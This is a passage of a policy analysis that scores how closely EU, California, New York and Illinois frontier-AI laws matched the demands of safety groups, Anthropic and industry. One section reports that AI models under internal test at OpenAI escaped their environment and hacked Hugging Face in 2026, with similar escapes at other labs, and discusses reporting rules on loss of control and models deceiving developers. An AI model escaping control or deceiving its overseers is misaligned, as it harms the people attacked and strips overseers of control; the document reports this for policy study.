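The safety groups had already suffered a loss before the compromise. On 1 December, Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, published its own compromise, which required independent outside auditors, and attributed that requirement to the Spanish plan for tiers. The presidency's draft of 28 November has no such requirement, so outside evaluation scores −50 for both groups when measured from the earlier Spanish plan.

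The main score still uses the absence of any law as its baseline, because Parliament's text was one side's opening position and could not have become law without the Council's agreement. Parliament's text is useful for showing what negotiators removed.

### Did industry win?

Corporate Europe Observatory thinks industry benefited from the Act. In February 2023, its report *The lobbying ghost in the machine* argued that pressure from American technology companies had led both Parliament and the Council to postpone the question of general-purpose AI. Parliament wrote Article 28b a few months later, so the companies' success in Parliament did not last.

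That November, Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 66% of the meetings members of Parliament had held on the Act in 2023 were with corporate interests, as were 86% of those held by senior Commission officials. Meta had sent EU governments 134 pages of proposed changes. These figures measure companies' access, not what they gained from it. Businesses also disagreed with each other. Stanford CRFM noted that Mistral and members of the trade association DigitalEurope opposed the tiers or the burden of complying, while the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small firms, wanted rules for foundation models.

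Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, from spring 2025, extends the argument to the Code of Practice, which explains how companies can meet their duties under the chapter. The investigation, carried out with the German group LobbyControl, found that companies developing the models had dedicated workshops with the Code's drafters that some 350 other organisations could not attend. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, where they heard that only minor changes were still possible.

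The investigation also found that Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask the drafters to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the risks companies must address to those they may consider. The third draft included this change. It also weakened several copyright commitments, for example by replacing due diligence on other people's datasets with "reasonable efforts" to obtain information. A request followed by the requested change is better evidence of influence than a count of meetings, although the drafters may have had their own reasons.

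On the opposite reading, the chapter exists because of safety advocates. FLI was circulating draft articles when few politicians had heard of general-purpose AI. In a May 2022 paper, it wrote that Voss had put forward a version of FLI's proposal, which would cover such systems by default, in a draft opinion for Parliament's legal affairs committee. Voss also defended the rules in November 2023, while FLI was campaigning against the self-regulation plan.

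But many others wanted these rules. FLI's paper relied on ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI, which had warned that leaving out general-purpose systems would put the whole burden on the businesses using them. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) describes an October 2022 letter in which ten civil society organisations, including the digital rights groups EDRi and Access Now, called for duties on providers before release. The creative industries also wanted the rules, hoping to learn whose work the companies had used for training. The table cannot separate FLI's contribution from theirs.

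Both readings fit the table because they compare the Act with different earlier texts. Corporate Europe Observatory says negotiators severely watered down most of the binding duties in December 2023. It is comparing the Act with earlier, stricter drafts, and FLI's figure of −20 is consistent with its claim. People who credit the safety groups compare the Act with a proposal that had no such chapter, which gives +50.

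The two sides also focus on different issues. Corporate Europe Observatory's main examples from the Code are discrimination and copyright, and neither is among the seven issues. The drafters made discrimination optional but kept nuclear risks and the loss of human oversight on the compulsory list. Industry could therefore defeat the rights groups on the Code while the safety groups lost little. The table supports the narrow conclusion that the Act, starting from nothing, moved a long way towards the positions of FLI and RCG but did not fully meet the demands that would have put outsiders in charge of checking the companies.

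### When to stop scoring

The scores above stop in June 2024, before the Commission published the final Code of Practice in July 2025. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the Code as a tool to help companies comply while outside bodies write the technical standards. The Code's safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

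The Code also calls for signatories to use independent evaluators. A company can skip this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. A coder who counted the Code as part of the outcome could raise the score for outside evaluation from 50 to 100, which would raise FLI's mean to 60.

The case for leaving the score at 50 is stronger. Companies do not have to sign the Code, and Meta refused. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* called voluntary codes of conduct "weak substitutes for mandatory regulation". The Code has more force than the codes in the self-regulation plan, because a company that doesn't sign must still satisfy Article 55. But Article 55 doesn't require an outside evaluator, so the law still lacks that requirement.

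The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package meant to simplify the rules. The European Commission's *Article 51* reproduces the article's consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, using a format that marks passages the Omnibus changed. It contains no such marks, and the threshold is still 10^25. The Commission says the package also centralises oversight of AI systems built on general-purpose models with the AI Office. That would give the office more to do without making it independent, so its code would stay at 50. The remaining codes follow the 2024 wording, so rescoring the amended Act would also require checking Articles 52 to 56 for marked changes.

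A threshold's effect can also change without an amendment. Bas cites an estimate that the cost of computation halves about every 30 months. At that rate, a training run that costs €40 million today would cost €10 million in five years, and more companies could afford to cross the threshold. Unless the Commission raises it, the safety duties will spread to more models, which is what FLI wanted. Algorithmic progress has the opposite effect, since it lets developers reach the same capabilities with less computation and stay below the threshold.

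The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* sets out. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

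None of this changes the scores, because the Act already contained these powers in 2024, but later decisions could. For example, if the Commission used Article 51 to raise the threshold to 10^26, the written rule would move away from RCG's position, but the code would stay at 50 on the three-value scale. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would raise the code to 100 and RCG's mean from 57 to 64.

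## California's SB 1047 and SB 53

California's legislature passed two bills on frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the stricter one, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the milder one, SB 53, a year later. In an illustrative coding of seven issues, the safety groups behind the bills score 0 on SB 1047. On SB 53, they score 60 if the analyst uses their 2025 demands and 43 if she uses their 2024 demands.

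### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside organisations that promote it and often help draft it. SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety, Encode and Economic Security Project Action.

The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis of the later bill, also summarises SB 1047. Developers of these models would have had to:

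- write a safety protocol before training, and take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm, such as mass casualties;
- keep the ability to shut the model down completely;
- assess the model before release, and hold it back if it posed an unreasonable risk;
- hire an outside auditor to check that they complied with the bill.

A new Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance, set standards for audits and updated the definition of a covered model. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer planned to train a covered model. An early text of the bill, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, defined a large cluster as one capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 12 days.

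If a model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30% for a repeat offence. If that computing cost $100 million, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also have asked a court to stop a violation before any harm occurred.

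### Anthropic's requests and the August amendments

On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) sent the Assembly Appropriations Committee a "support if amended" letter about SB 1047. The company promised to support the bill if legislators made all of its requested changes, and said it might support the bill if they made only some. The letter lists each change separately, which makes Anthropic's position unusually easy to score.

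Anthropic objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to sue a company over inadequate safety measures before anything had gone wrong. It argued that nobody yet knew which measures worked. Its own staff had spent months drafting a safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic wanted companies to decide what went into their own safety plans. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care.

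The letter makes six main requests and nine minor ones. Legislators amended the bill in mid-August, and on 21 August Anthropic wrote to Newsom about the result. This second letter and the committee's summary of the bill provide enough information to code seven issues. On each issue, 0 means that the July bill did not change, and 100 means that legislators made the change Anthropic wanted. Anthropic's attainment score equals the outcome because the July bill is the baseline.

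| Anthropic's request | s | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing plans, false statements and imminent danger | +50 | Much narrower, but the Attorney General could still seek a court order over any part of the bill |
| Let the quality of a company's plan count in liability cases | +100 | The amended bill did this |
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | +50 | It disappeared, but another agency took over some of its powers |
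| Have companies publish a redacted plan instead of filing it with the state | +100 | The public would have seen a redacted version |
| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | 0 | No change |
| Narrow whistleblower protection and leave out contractors | 0 | No change |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | 0 | No change |

The mean score is 300/7, or about 43. This is close to Anthropic's own judgement that the new text was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill".

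That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the August letter omits seven other requests from Anthropic. They include an end to uniform pricing rules for computing, the removal of criminal penalties, and a higher threshold for treating a modified model as a new one. The mean rises to 71 if legislators granted all seven and falls to 21 if they granted none. Weighting makes much less difference, since counting the main requests twice as heavily as the minor ones gives a mean of 42.

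Anthropic thought the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its drawbacks but said it was not certain of this. Others remained opposed, including House Science Committee Democrats (2024), who acknowledged the improvements but told the speaker of the Assembly on 19 August that the bill still had substantial problems.

### What a veto does to the scores

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticised it for ignoring whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted".

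A veto makes every attainment score zero, but other measures give different results. The table compares three actors on audits: a sponsor that wanted yearly outside audits, a hypothetical company that would have accepted internal ones, and a hypothetical opponent that wanted none.

| Measure | Sponsor (x = 100) | Company (x = 50) | Opponent (x = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainment score | 0 | 0 | 0 |
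| Distance to outcome (smaller is better) | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Fractional score | 0 | 0 | none |
| Paired points | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Score with credit for closeness (0 to 2) | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 |

Measured by simple distance, the opponent won completely, which matches how people in Sacramento would have described the outcome. The attainment score gives the same result if the baseline is the bill the legislature passed. The sponsor then scores −100 on audits, the opponent +100 and the company 0.

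SB 1047 is easier to justify as a baseline than the European Parliament's text, because it needed only the governor's signature to become law. The main score still uses existing law as its baseline, so that it can be compared with the scores for other laws.

### How SB 53 changed on its way to signature

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group's final report, in June 2025, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risks and outsiders check those disclosures. The report did not endorse any particular bill.

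The working group called third-party risk assessment essential, because developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of a new technology. It recommended requiring developers to report serious incidents and allowing users to report them too. It suggested wider protection for whistleblowers, since a company can do something dangerous without breaking any law. It also warned against thresholds based on company size, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small firm with an influential model.

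SB 53 began as a much smaller bill that protected whistleblowers and planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The Senate passed it 37–0 in May 2025, before the bill required anyone to publish a safety plan, so the vote is not evidence of what senators thought about such plans.

Senator Scott Wiener turned SB 53 into a transparency bill on 8 July. The new text drew on the working group's report and made AI companies' voluntary commitments compulsory, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations and report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General.

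Eight days later the Assembly's privacy committee voted 9–0 to add more requirements, including outside audits. The technology industry had objected, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The committee's staff compared letting AI developers assess themselves to letting students grade their own exams. The audits would not start until 2030 because few firms could yet audit an AI developer.

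In early September, legislators removed the audits again. In a second analysis, for a hearing on 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the cuts and said legislators made them "to address opposition concerns". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reported that the law became weaker after industry lobbying. The table compares the two July texts with the signed law, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces.

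| Provision | 8 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Shutdown | Nothing | Companies disclose whether they can shut a model down | Nothing |
| Highest penalty | Left blank | $10 million | $1 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Same as 17 July |
| Loss of control counts as an incident if it causes | Death, injury or damage to property | Death, injury or damage to property | Death or injury |
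| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees who deal with safety risks |
| Companies with the main duties | Those that have trained a model with over 10^26 operations | The same, if revenue exceeds $100 million | The same, if revenue exceeds $500 million |

The committee's list mentions only one cut to the whistleblower clause, the removal of contractors, which also excludes outside testers and auditors. The signed law also limits the new protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models but has no safety role must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct.

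Some changes went the other way. The July text scaled penalties, and the $10 million maximum applied only to a company that had knowingly endangered people more than once. For a harmless, unintentional lapse, such as publishing a report late, the limit was $10,000, and a first offender had 30 days to fix the violation. The signed law has no grace period and a single limit of $1 million, with the penalty depending on the severity of the violation. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations complained that a company could face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error.

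The September text also extended some duties to developers with less than $100 million in revenue, which the 17 July text exempted. They now have to report incidents and publish a short report on each new model. But large developers no longer have to publish their assessments of the risks from using models internally. Instead, they send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

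The Assembly passed the bill 59–7, and the Senate agreed to the changes 29–8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*). Governor Newsom's office presented the law as a set of "commonsense guardrails" that would also encourage innovation (*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

### Who supported SB 53, and what they had read

SB 53's sponsors were Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The supporters listed in the committee's September analysis include the Future of Life Institute, trade unions and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, is not listed. Encode appears three times, as Encode, Encode AI Corporation and Encode Justice.

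Most of the registered opponents were trade associations, such as TechNet and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. OpenAI is not on the committee's list, but *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company as an opponent of the law. A scorer who relied only on official lists would have no position for OpenAI.

Letters quoted in official analyses can also be out of date. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) printed a letter from the Secure AI Project that praised the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a large developer, which legislators had already removed. The same analysis quotes the Chamber of Progress, an industry association, objecting to a threshold of $100 million in computing costs. SB 1047 had a similar threshold, but the $100 million in SB 53 was a revenue figure and had since risen to $500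 million.

Supporters had little chance to object to the September cuts. Committee staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. At the hearing, the chair allowed two witnesses on each side, with two minutes each, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The public record therefore shows the safety groups' views of the July text much better than their views of the text that became law.

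One of the opponents' arguments is easy to miscode. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies said that SB 53 should also cover powerful models from small companies, and cited the working group's warning about thresholds based on company size. Taken literally, this puts them at the strict end of the scale for coverage. They may have meant it, since they had said the same about SB 1047, but it also let them use the governor's own experts against the bill. A careful coder would record the argument and note that the same letter asked for lighter duties almost everywhere else.

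### Scoring the two bills together

Encode is the only one of the five main safety groups that sponsored both bills, so the scores use its positions. They take its 2024 positions from SB 1047 as the legislature passed it and its 2025 positions from the SB 53 text of 8 July. A bill's text is weaker evidence of a sponsor's position than a letter, because the sponsor may settle for what the bill's author will accept. The 2024 positions probably understate what Encode first wanted, since legislators had already amended the bill.

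The reversion point is 0 on every issue. "None" means the July 2025 text contained no demand on that issue. On coverage, a threshold of 10^26 operations scores 50, as it would on the EU scale.

| Issue | 2024 position | SB 1047: O | SB 1047: s | 2025 position | SB 53: O | SB 53: s from 2025 position | SB 53: s from 2024 position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | +100 | +100 |
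| Outside audits | 100 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| Shutdown ability | 100 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| Liability and penalties | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | +50 | +50 |
| Incident reporting | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | +50 | +50 |
| Whistleblowers | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | +50 | +50 |
| Coverage threshold | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | +50 | +50 |
| Mean | | | 0 | | | +60 | +43 |

SB 53 gets 100 for safety plans because large developers must publish a plan and comply with it. It gets 0 for audits because a company only has to describe how it uses outside evaluators, and may use none. Penalties get 50 because the law fines companies that break its rules but, unlike SB 1047, does not make them liable for the harm their models cause. Incidents and whistleblowers also get 50 each because the law's duties in both areas leave out many cases.

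Encode's score rose from 0 to 60 between the two bills. If it had kept all its 2024 demands, its score would have risen to 43. The other 17 points came from Encode dropping its demands for audits and a shutdown ability, which removed two zeros from the average.

The fractional score shows a larger effect because it also reflects demands that were reduced but not dropped. In 2025 Encode asked only for fines, where SB 1047 had also included liability, and it got them. Encode's mean fractional score on SB 53 is 0.8 with its 2025 positions and 0.5 with its 2024 positions. By this measure, reduced demands account for more than a third of the improvement.

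The share of the improvement that comes from smaller demands depends on which issues are listed. SB 1047 also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, created a state board and required operators of computing clusters to check their customers. SB 53 had none of these provisions, even in its July version. If all three are added to the list, the score based on the 2024 positions falls to 30, and smaller demands account for half of the improvement.

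The result also depends on which July text represents Encode's position. If the analyst uses the text of 17 July instead of the one from nine days earlier, Encode has a position on audits (100) and on shutdown (50), and the mean is 43. The attainment score then shows no effect of smaller demands. The earlier text is the better choice because the committee proposed the audits, and the Secure AI Project did not ask for them in its letter supporting the July bill.

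The 17 July text is a more useful baseline because it shows what was lost in the September negotiations. With that baseline and the 2024 positions, Encode scores −36. Its negative scores are −100 on audits and −50 each on shutdown, incidents and whistleblowers.

SB 53 fully meets five of the seven requests from Anthropic's 2024 letter, listed in the earlier table. It limits enforcement to violations such as missing documents and broken promises, creates no new regulator, lets companies redact their plans, requires no customer checks and allows 15 days to report most incidents. The whistleblower request scores 50 because the bill excludes contractors but still lets employees report dangers that break no rule. The liability request scores 0. The mean is 550/7, or 79, compared with 43 for the amended SB 1047.

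That figure overstates how well Anthropic's requests were met, because it doesn't reflect the importance of shared liability after a catastrophe, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. If that request counts as much as the other six together, the mean drops to 46. Anthropic still endorsed SB 53, and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

The 79 and Encode's 43 come from different lists of issues, so the gap between them means little. The four points on which SB 1047 directly conflicted with Anthropic's letter are more informative: customer checks, a new state body, protection for contractors and the deadline for reporting incidents. SB 53 matches Anthropic's position on all four.

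### The incident the law did not cover

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. Constantin reports that none of these incidents triggered SB 53's disclosure rules, and that the public learned of the hack because OpenAI revealed it. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

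Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" counts only if the incident killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or did more than $1 billion of damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of such a catastrophe.

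The July 2025 text might have covered the hack. It included any loss of control that caused damage to or loss of property, and it defined property to include intangible property. Lawyers could at least have argued over whether stolen data or a compromised server met that definition. The September amendment that lowered the incident code from 100 to 50 removed the relevant wording.

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin calls it the first major AI lab to do so. OpenAI wants the law to cover models that are still in training or under evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It defines these incidents narrowly, as cases where a model could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

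A change like this can reverse the sign of a score if the analyst uses the wrong date. Suppose OpenAI's position on incident reporting in 2025 was 0, meaning no new duty. SB 53 then gets a score of −50. If the analyst instead uses the 2026 request and codes it as 100, the same law gets +50, as if OpenAI had won. The analyst should score the 2025 law against the 2025 position and use the 2026 request to score any later amendment separately. A coder could reasonably put that request below 100, because it concerns only one kind of incident.

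Wiener drew a different lesson and said that Newsom should have signed the original bill, as Pho reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that Cuéllar helped write, defends SB 53 as a critical first step and concludes that California must make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents and strengthen outside evaluation of models. Both are among the areas where the law fell short of what Encode had asked for in 2024.

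SB 53 is now the reversion point for any later bill in California. It scores 0 on audits and 50 on incident reporting, so requiring yearly outside audits would add up to 100 points on audits, and restoring the July 2025 definition of an incident would add 50 on incident reporting.

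## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law

Proposals to require outside audits failed in California in 2024 and 2025. They also failed in New York, where Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but Illinois made such audits a legal requirement in July 2026. New York's act went through several versions, which show how much a score depends on its baseline. In an illustrative coding, Encode's score for the same final text is +58, +8 or −42, depending on the baseline.

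### A signature with a condition

New York's governor can bargain over a bill after the legislature has passed it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she agrees on changes with the sponsor and legislative leaders and signs the original bill in return. The leaders then introduce the changes in a second bill, called a chapter amendment. The changes can be technical or can greatly weaken the original bill. The legislature is not required to pass the amendment, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, and Governor Hochul has changed about one bill in seven this way.

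Both houses passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, but it did not formally reach Governor Hochul until 9 December, according to Plural's *S 6953* (2025). She struck out the whole text and proposed language almost identical to California's SB 53. Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, quotes a source who understood the message as "take it or leave it". Legislators thought California's law was too weak to copy. Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reported that a veto looked likely if this was her last offer.

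Governor Hochul signed the June text on 19 December 2025. She wrote in her approval memo that she did so "on the basis of this agreement", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The agreement became bill S8828, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

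In the meantime, the June text was formally New York law. It was due to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after it became law. Read literally, the dates mean the stricter version was in force for eight days, until S8828 repealed it and set a new start date of 1 January 2027.

### Four versions of one act

Three of the four versions are public: the introduced bill (New York State Assembly, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), the version that passed in June (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), and the final text, S8828 (New York State Senate, 2026). The evidence for the fourth, Hochul's offer, comes from journalists who saw the draft or spoke to people who had read it.

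| Provision | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Governor's offer, December 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly | None | None | None |
| Releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Banned | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What counts as an incident | Includes evidence of increased risk | Includes evidence of increased risk | Mostly actual harm | Mostly actual harm |
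| Highest fine, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of computing cost | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| Whistleblower clause | Employees and contractors | None | Unclear | None |
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing | Over $100 million spent on computing | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million |
| New oversight office | None | None | None | In the Department of Financial Services |

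Accounts disagree on whether Hochul's offer kept the duty to report security incidents. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) lists it among the things she removed. Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, wrote that she kept it but allowed 15 days to report, or less if lives were in danger. The table uses Dayen's version because it matches SB 53, which the offer copied. It is unclear whether the offer included SB 53's whistleblower clause.

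The change in fines between March and June helped the biggest companies. The introduced bill, from March, capped fines at 5% of computing costs for a first violation and 15% for later ones, while the June text set fixed limits of $10 million and $30 million. The June limits were lower for any company that had spent more than $200 million. A company that had spent $1 billion on training its frontier models could have faced a fine of $50 million for a first violation under the March text, but $10 million under the June text. The final law cut the first-violation limit to $1 million and dropped the Attorney General's power to seek a court order under the act.

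The 72-hour reporting deadline remains but applies to fewer events. The June text required a company to report a model acting on its own, or an escape of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), if the event was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 might well have qualified. S8828 uses California's narrower definition, which did not cover the hack.

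The final text uses revenue instead of spending to decide which companies have the main duties. Lapowsky points out that a developer can build a powerful model before it earns much, but MultiState thinks the change matters little because either test covers the most advanced developers. The final text also leaves out distilled models, which developers train to imitate larger ones. The June text covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, to reach companies such as DeepSeek.

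Some changes strengthened the bill. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that safety plans must now explain "in detail" how a company "handles" risks, where California's law requires them to explain how it "approaches" risks. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, the final law requires a public report on each new model, which the June text did not. It also counts a risk as catastrophic if more than 50 people could die or be seriously injured, compared with 100 in the June text.

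The new office has powers that no California agency has under SB 53. Large developers must file a statement naming their main owners and renew it every two years, and the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. They also share the cost of running the office. The office can write rules, including new reporting requirements. A later governor could make the law stricter this way without new legislation, though the rules could not add a ban on releases.

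### When New York lost its audits

National Law Review wrongly lists third-party audits among the duties in the bill the legislature passed. The March text has a long audit clause that is missing from the June text, and MultiState confirms that an earlier amendment had removed it, along with the whistleblower section. Assembly member Alex Bores, who introduced the bill, explained that New York's labour law already covered most of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

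A coder who relied on National Law Review would mistakenly score the June text at 100 on audits, then record a change of −100 for the final law and attribute it to Hochul's rewrite. The June text should score 0, so the December negotiations changed nothing on audits. The 100-point loss appears only if the analyst measures from the introduced bill.

### What the safety groups asked for

Encode backed the June text, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. This is the best available evidence of a safety group's stated position on the bill, though it is weaker than a letter listing demands. The June text no longer included audits, but Encode's support for it does not show that the group had stopped wanting them.

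Many of the act's other supporters were not AI safety groups. In a letter from the Tech Oversight Project (2025), New York parents, some of whom had lost children to the harms of chatbots and social media, asked Hochul to sign the bill as passed.

When Bores introduced the bill, he wrote that AI companies should have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The final law includes the plan and the disclosure. Because these four demands came from a legislator, they cannot substitute for Encode's, but they show what the bill was originally meant to do.

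### One outcome, three baselines

The table scores Encode on six issues from the June text. The deadline for reporting incidents and the definition of an incident are separate issues because the negotiators settled them differently. A 72-hour deadline scores 100, and a 15-day deadline scores 50. Fines and coverage need new scales because New York's dispute was about the size of the fines and the test for deciding which companies have the main duties. A maximum fine of at least $10 million for a first violation scores 100, and a lower maximum scores 50. For coverage, a test based on computing costs scores 100, and one that exempts companies with low revenue from the main duties scores 50.

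Encode's position is 100 on every issue.

| Issue | June text | Governor's offer | Final text (O) | s from no law | s from the offer | s from the June text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | 100 | 100 | 100 | +100 | 0 | 0 |
| Ban on releases with unreasonable risk | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Definition of an incident | 100 | 50 | 50 | +50 | 0 | −50 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 100 | 50 | 100 | +100 | +50 | 0 |
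| Highest fine | 100 | 50 | 50 | +50 | 0 | −50 |
| Companies covered | 100 | 50 | 50 | +50 | 0 | −50 |
| Mean | 100 | 50 | 58 | +58 | +8 | −42 |

The row for fines shows the same outcome as a gain, no change and a loss:

From no law: |100 − 0| − |100 − 50| = +50

From the offer: |100 − 50| − |100 − 50| = 0

From the June text: |100 − 100| − |100 − 50| = −50

Since Encode's position is the June text itself, its scores from that baseline cannot rise above zero.

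The +8 is fragile because all of it comes from the deadline. If incident reporting were one issue, as in the California table, the final text and the offer would both score 50 on it, and the gain would disappear. But in December legislators also won the $3 million fine for repeat violations and stricter wording on safety plans, which the three-value scale does not register.

The new office first came up in those negotiations, so it belongs on a separate list. Encode had sponsored a state board for frontier models in SB 1047, which suggests a position of 100. An office inside an existing department scores 50, as the EU's AI Office did. With that score, the new office is the only provision that counts as a gain from all three baselines, and adding it changes the means to +57, +14 and −29.

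Encode had also sought audits and whistleblower protection in California. The final RAISE Act contains neither, so adding them to the list of Encode's demands would lower the mean score from 58 to 44 with no law as the baseline. With the introduced bill as the baseline, the mean for this wider list would be −56.

### Which baseline to use

If the talks had failed in December, Hochul would probably have vetoed the bill, leaving New York with no law. The main score therefore uses no law as the reversion point for the deal as a whole, as it does in the other jurisdictions.

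The June text has a better claim to being scored than most drafts, though. It was law for three months after Hochul signed it, and would have remained law if legislators had refused to pass S8828. The European Parliament's 2023 text never had that status. But the June text was never likely to last, because Hochul signed it only on legislators' promise to change it, and they could hardly have expected another such deal if they had broken that promise.

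SB 53 already applied to the same companies, so the governor's offer was close to what they had to do anyway. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between "signing this bill and a veto". The +8 therefore roughly measures what New York added to the companies' existing duties, while the +58 includes duties that California had already imposed.

The choice of baseline also affects how well the industry appears to have done. Tech:NYC, a trade group, asked Hochul to match California's framework. If its position on each issue matches SB 53, it scores +42 measured from no law, −8 from the offer and +42 from the June text. The safety group Encode also has a positive score when measured from no law, but its other two scores have the opposite signs to Tech:NYC's, +8 from the offer and −42 from the June text.

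Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the signed act as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy", which fits a positive score. The group lost only on the deadline. The New York Law Journal (2025) reports strong but unsuccessful efforts to extend it to as many as 15 days. Placing the group exactly at SB 53 is an approximation, because Lapowsky's sources said it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording. The group also premised its statement on Congress not having acted, so it may have liked SB 53 only in comparison with something stricter.

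### Illinois requires the audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make large AI developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year.

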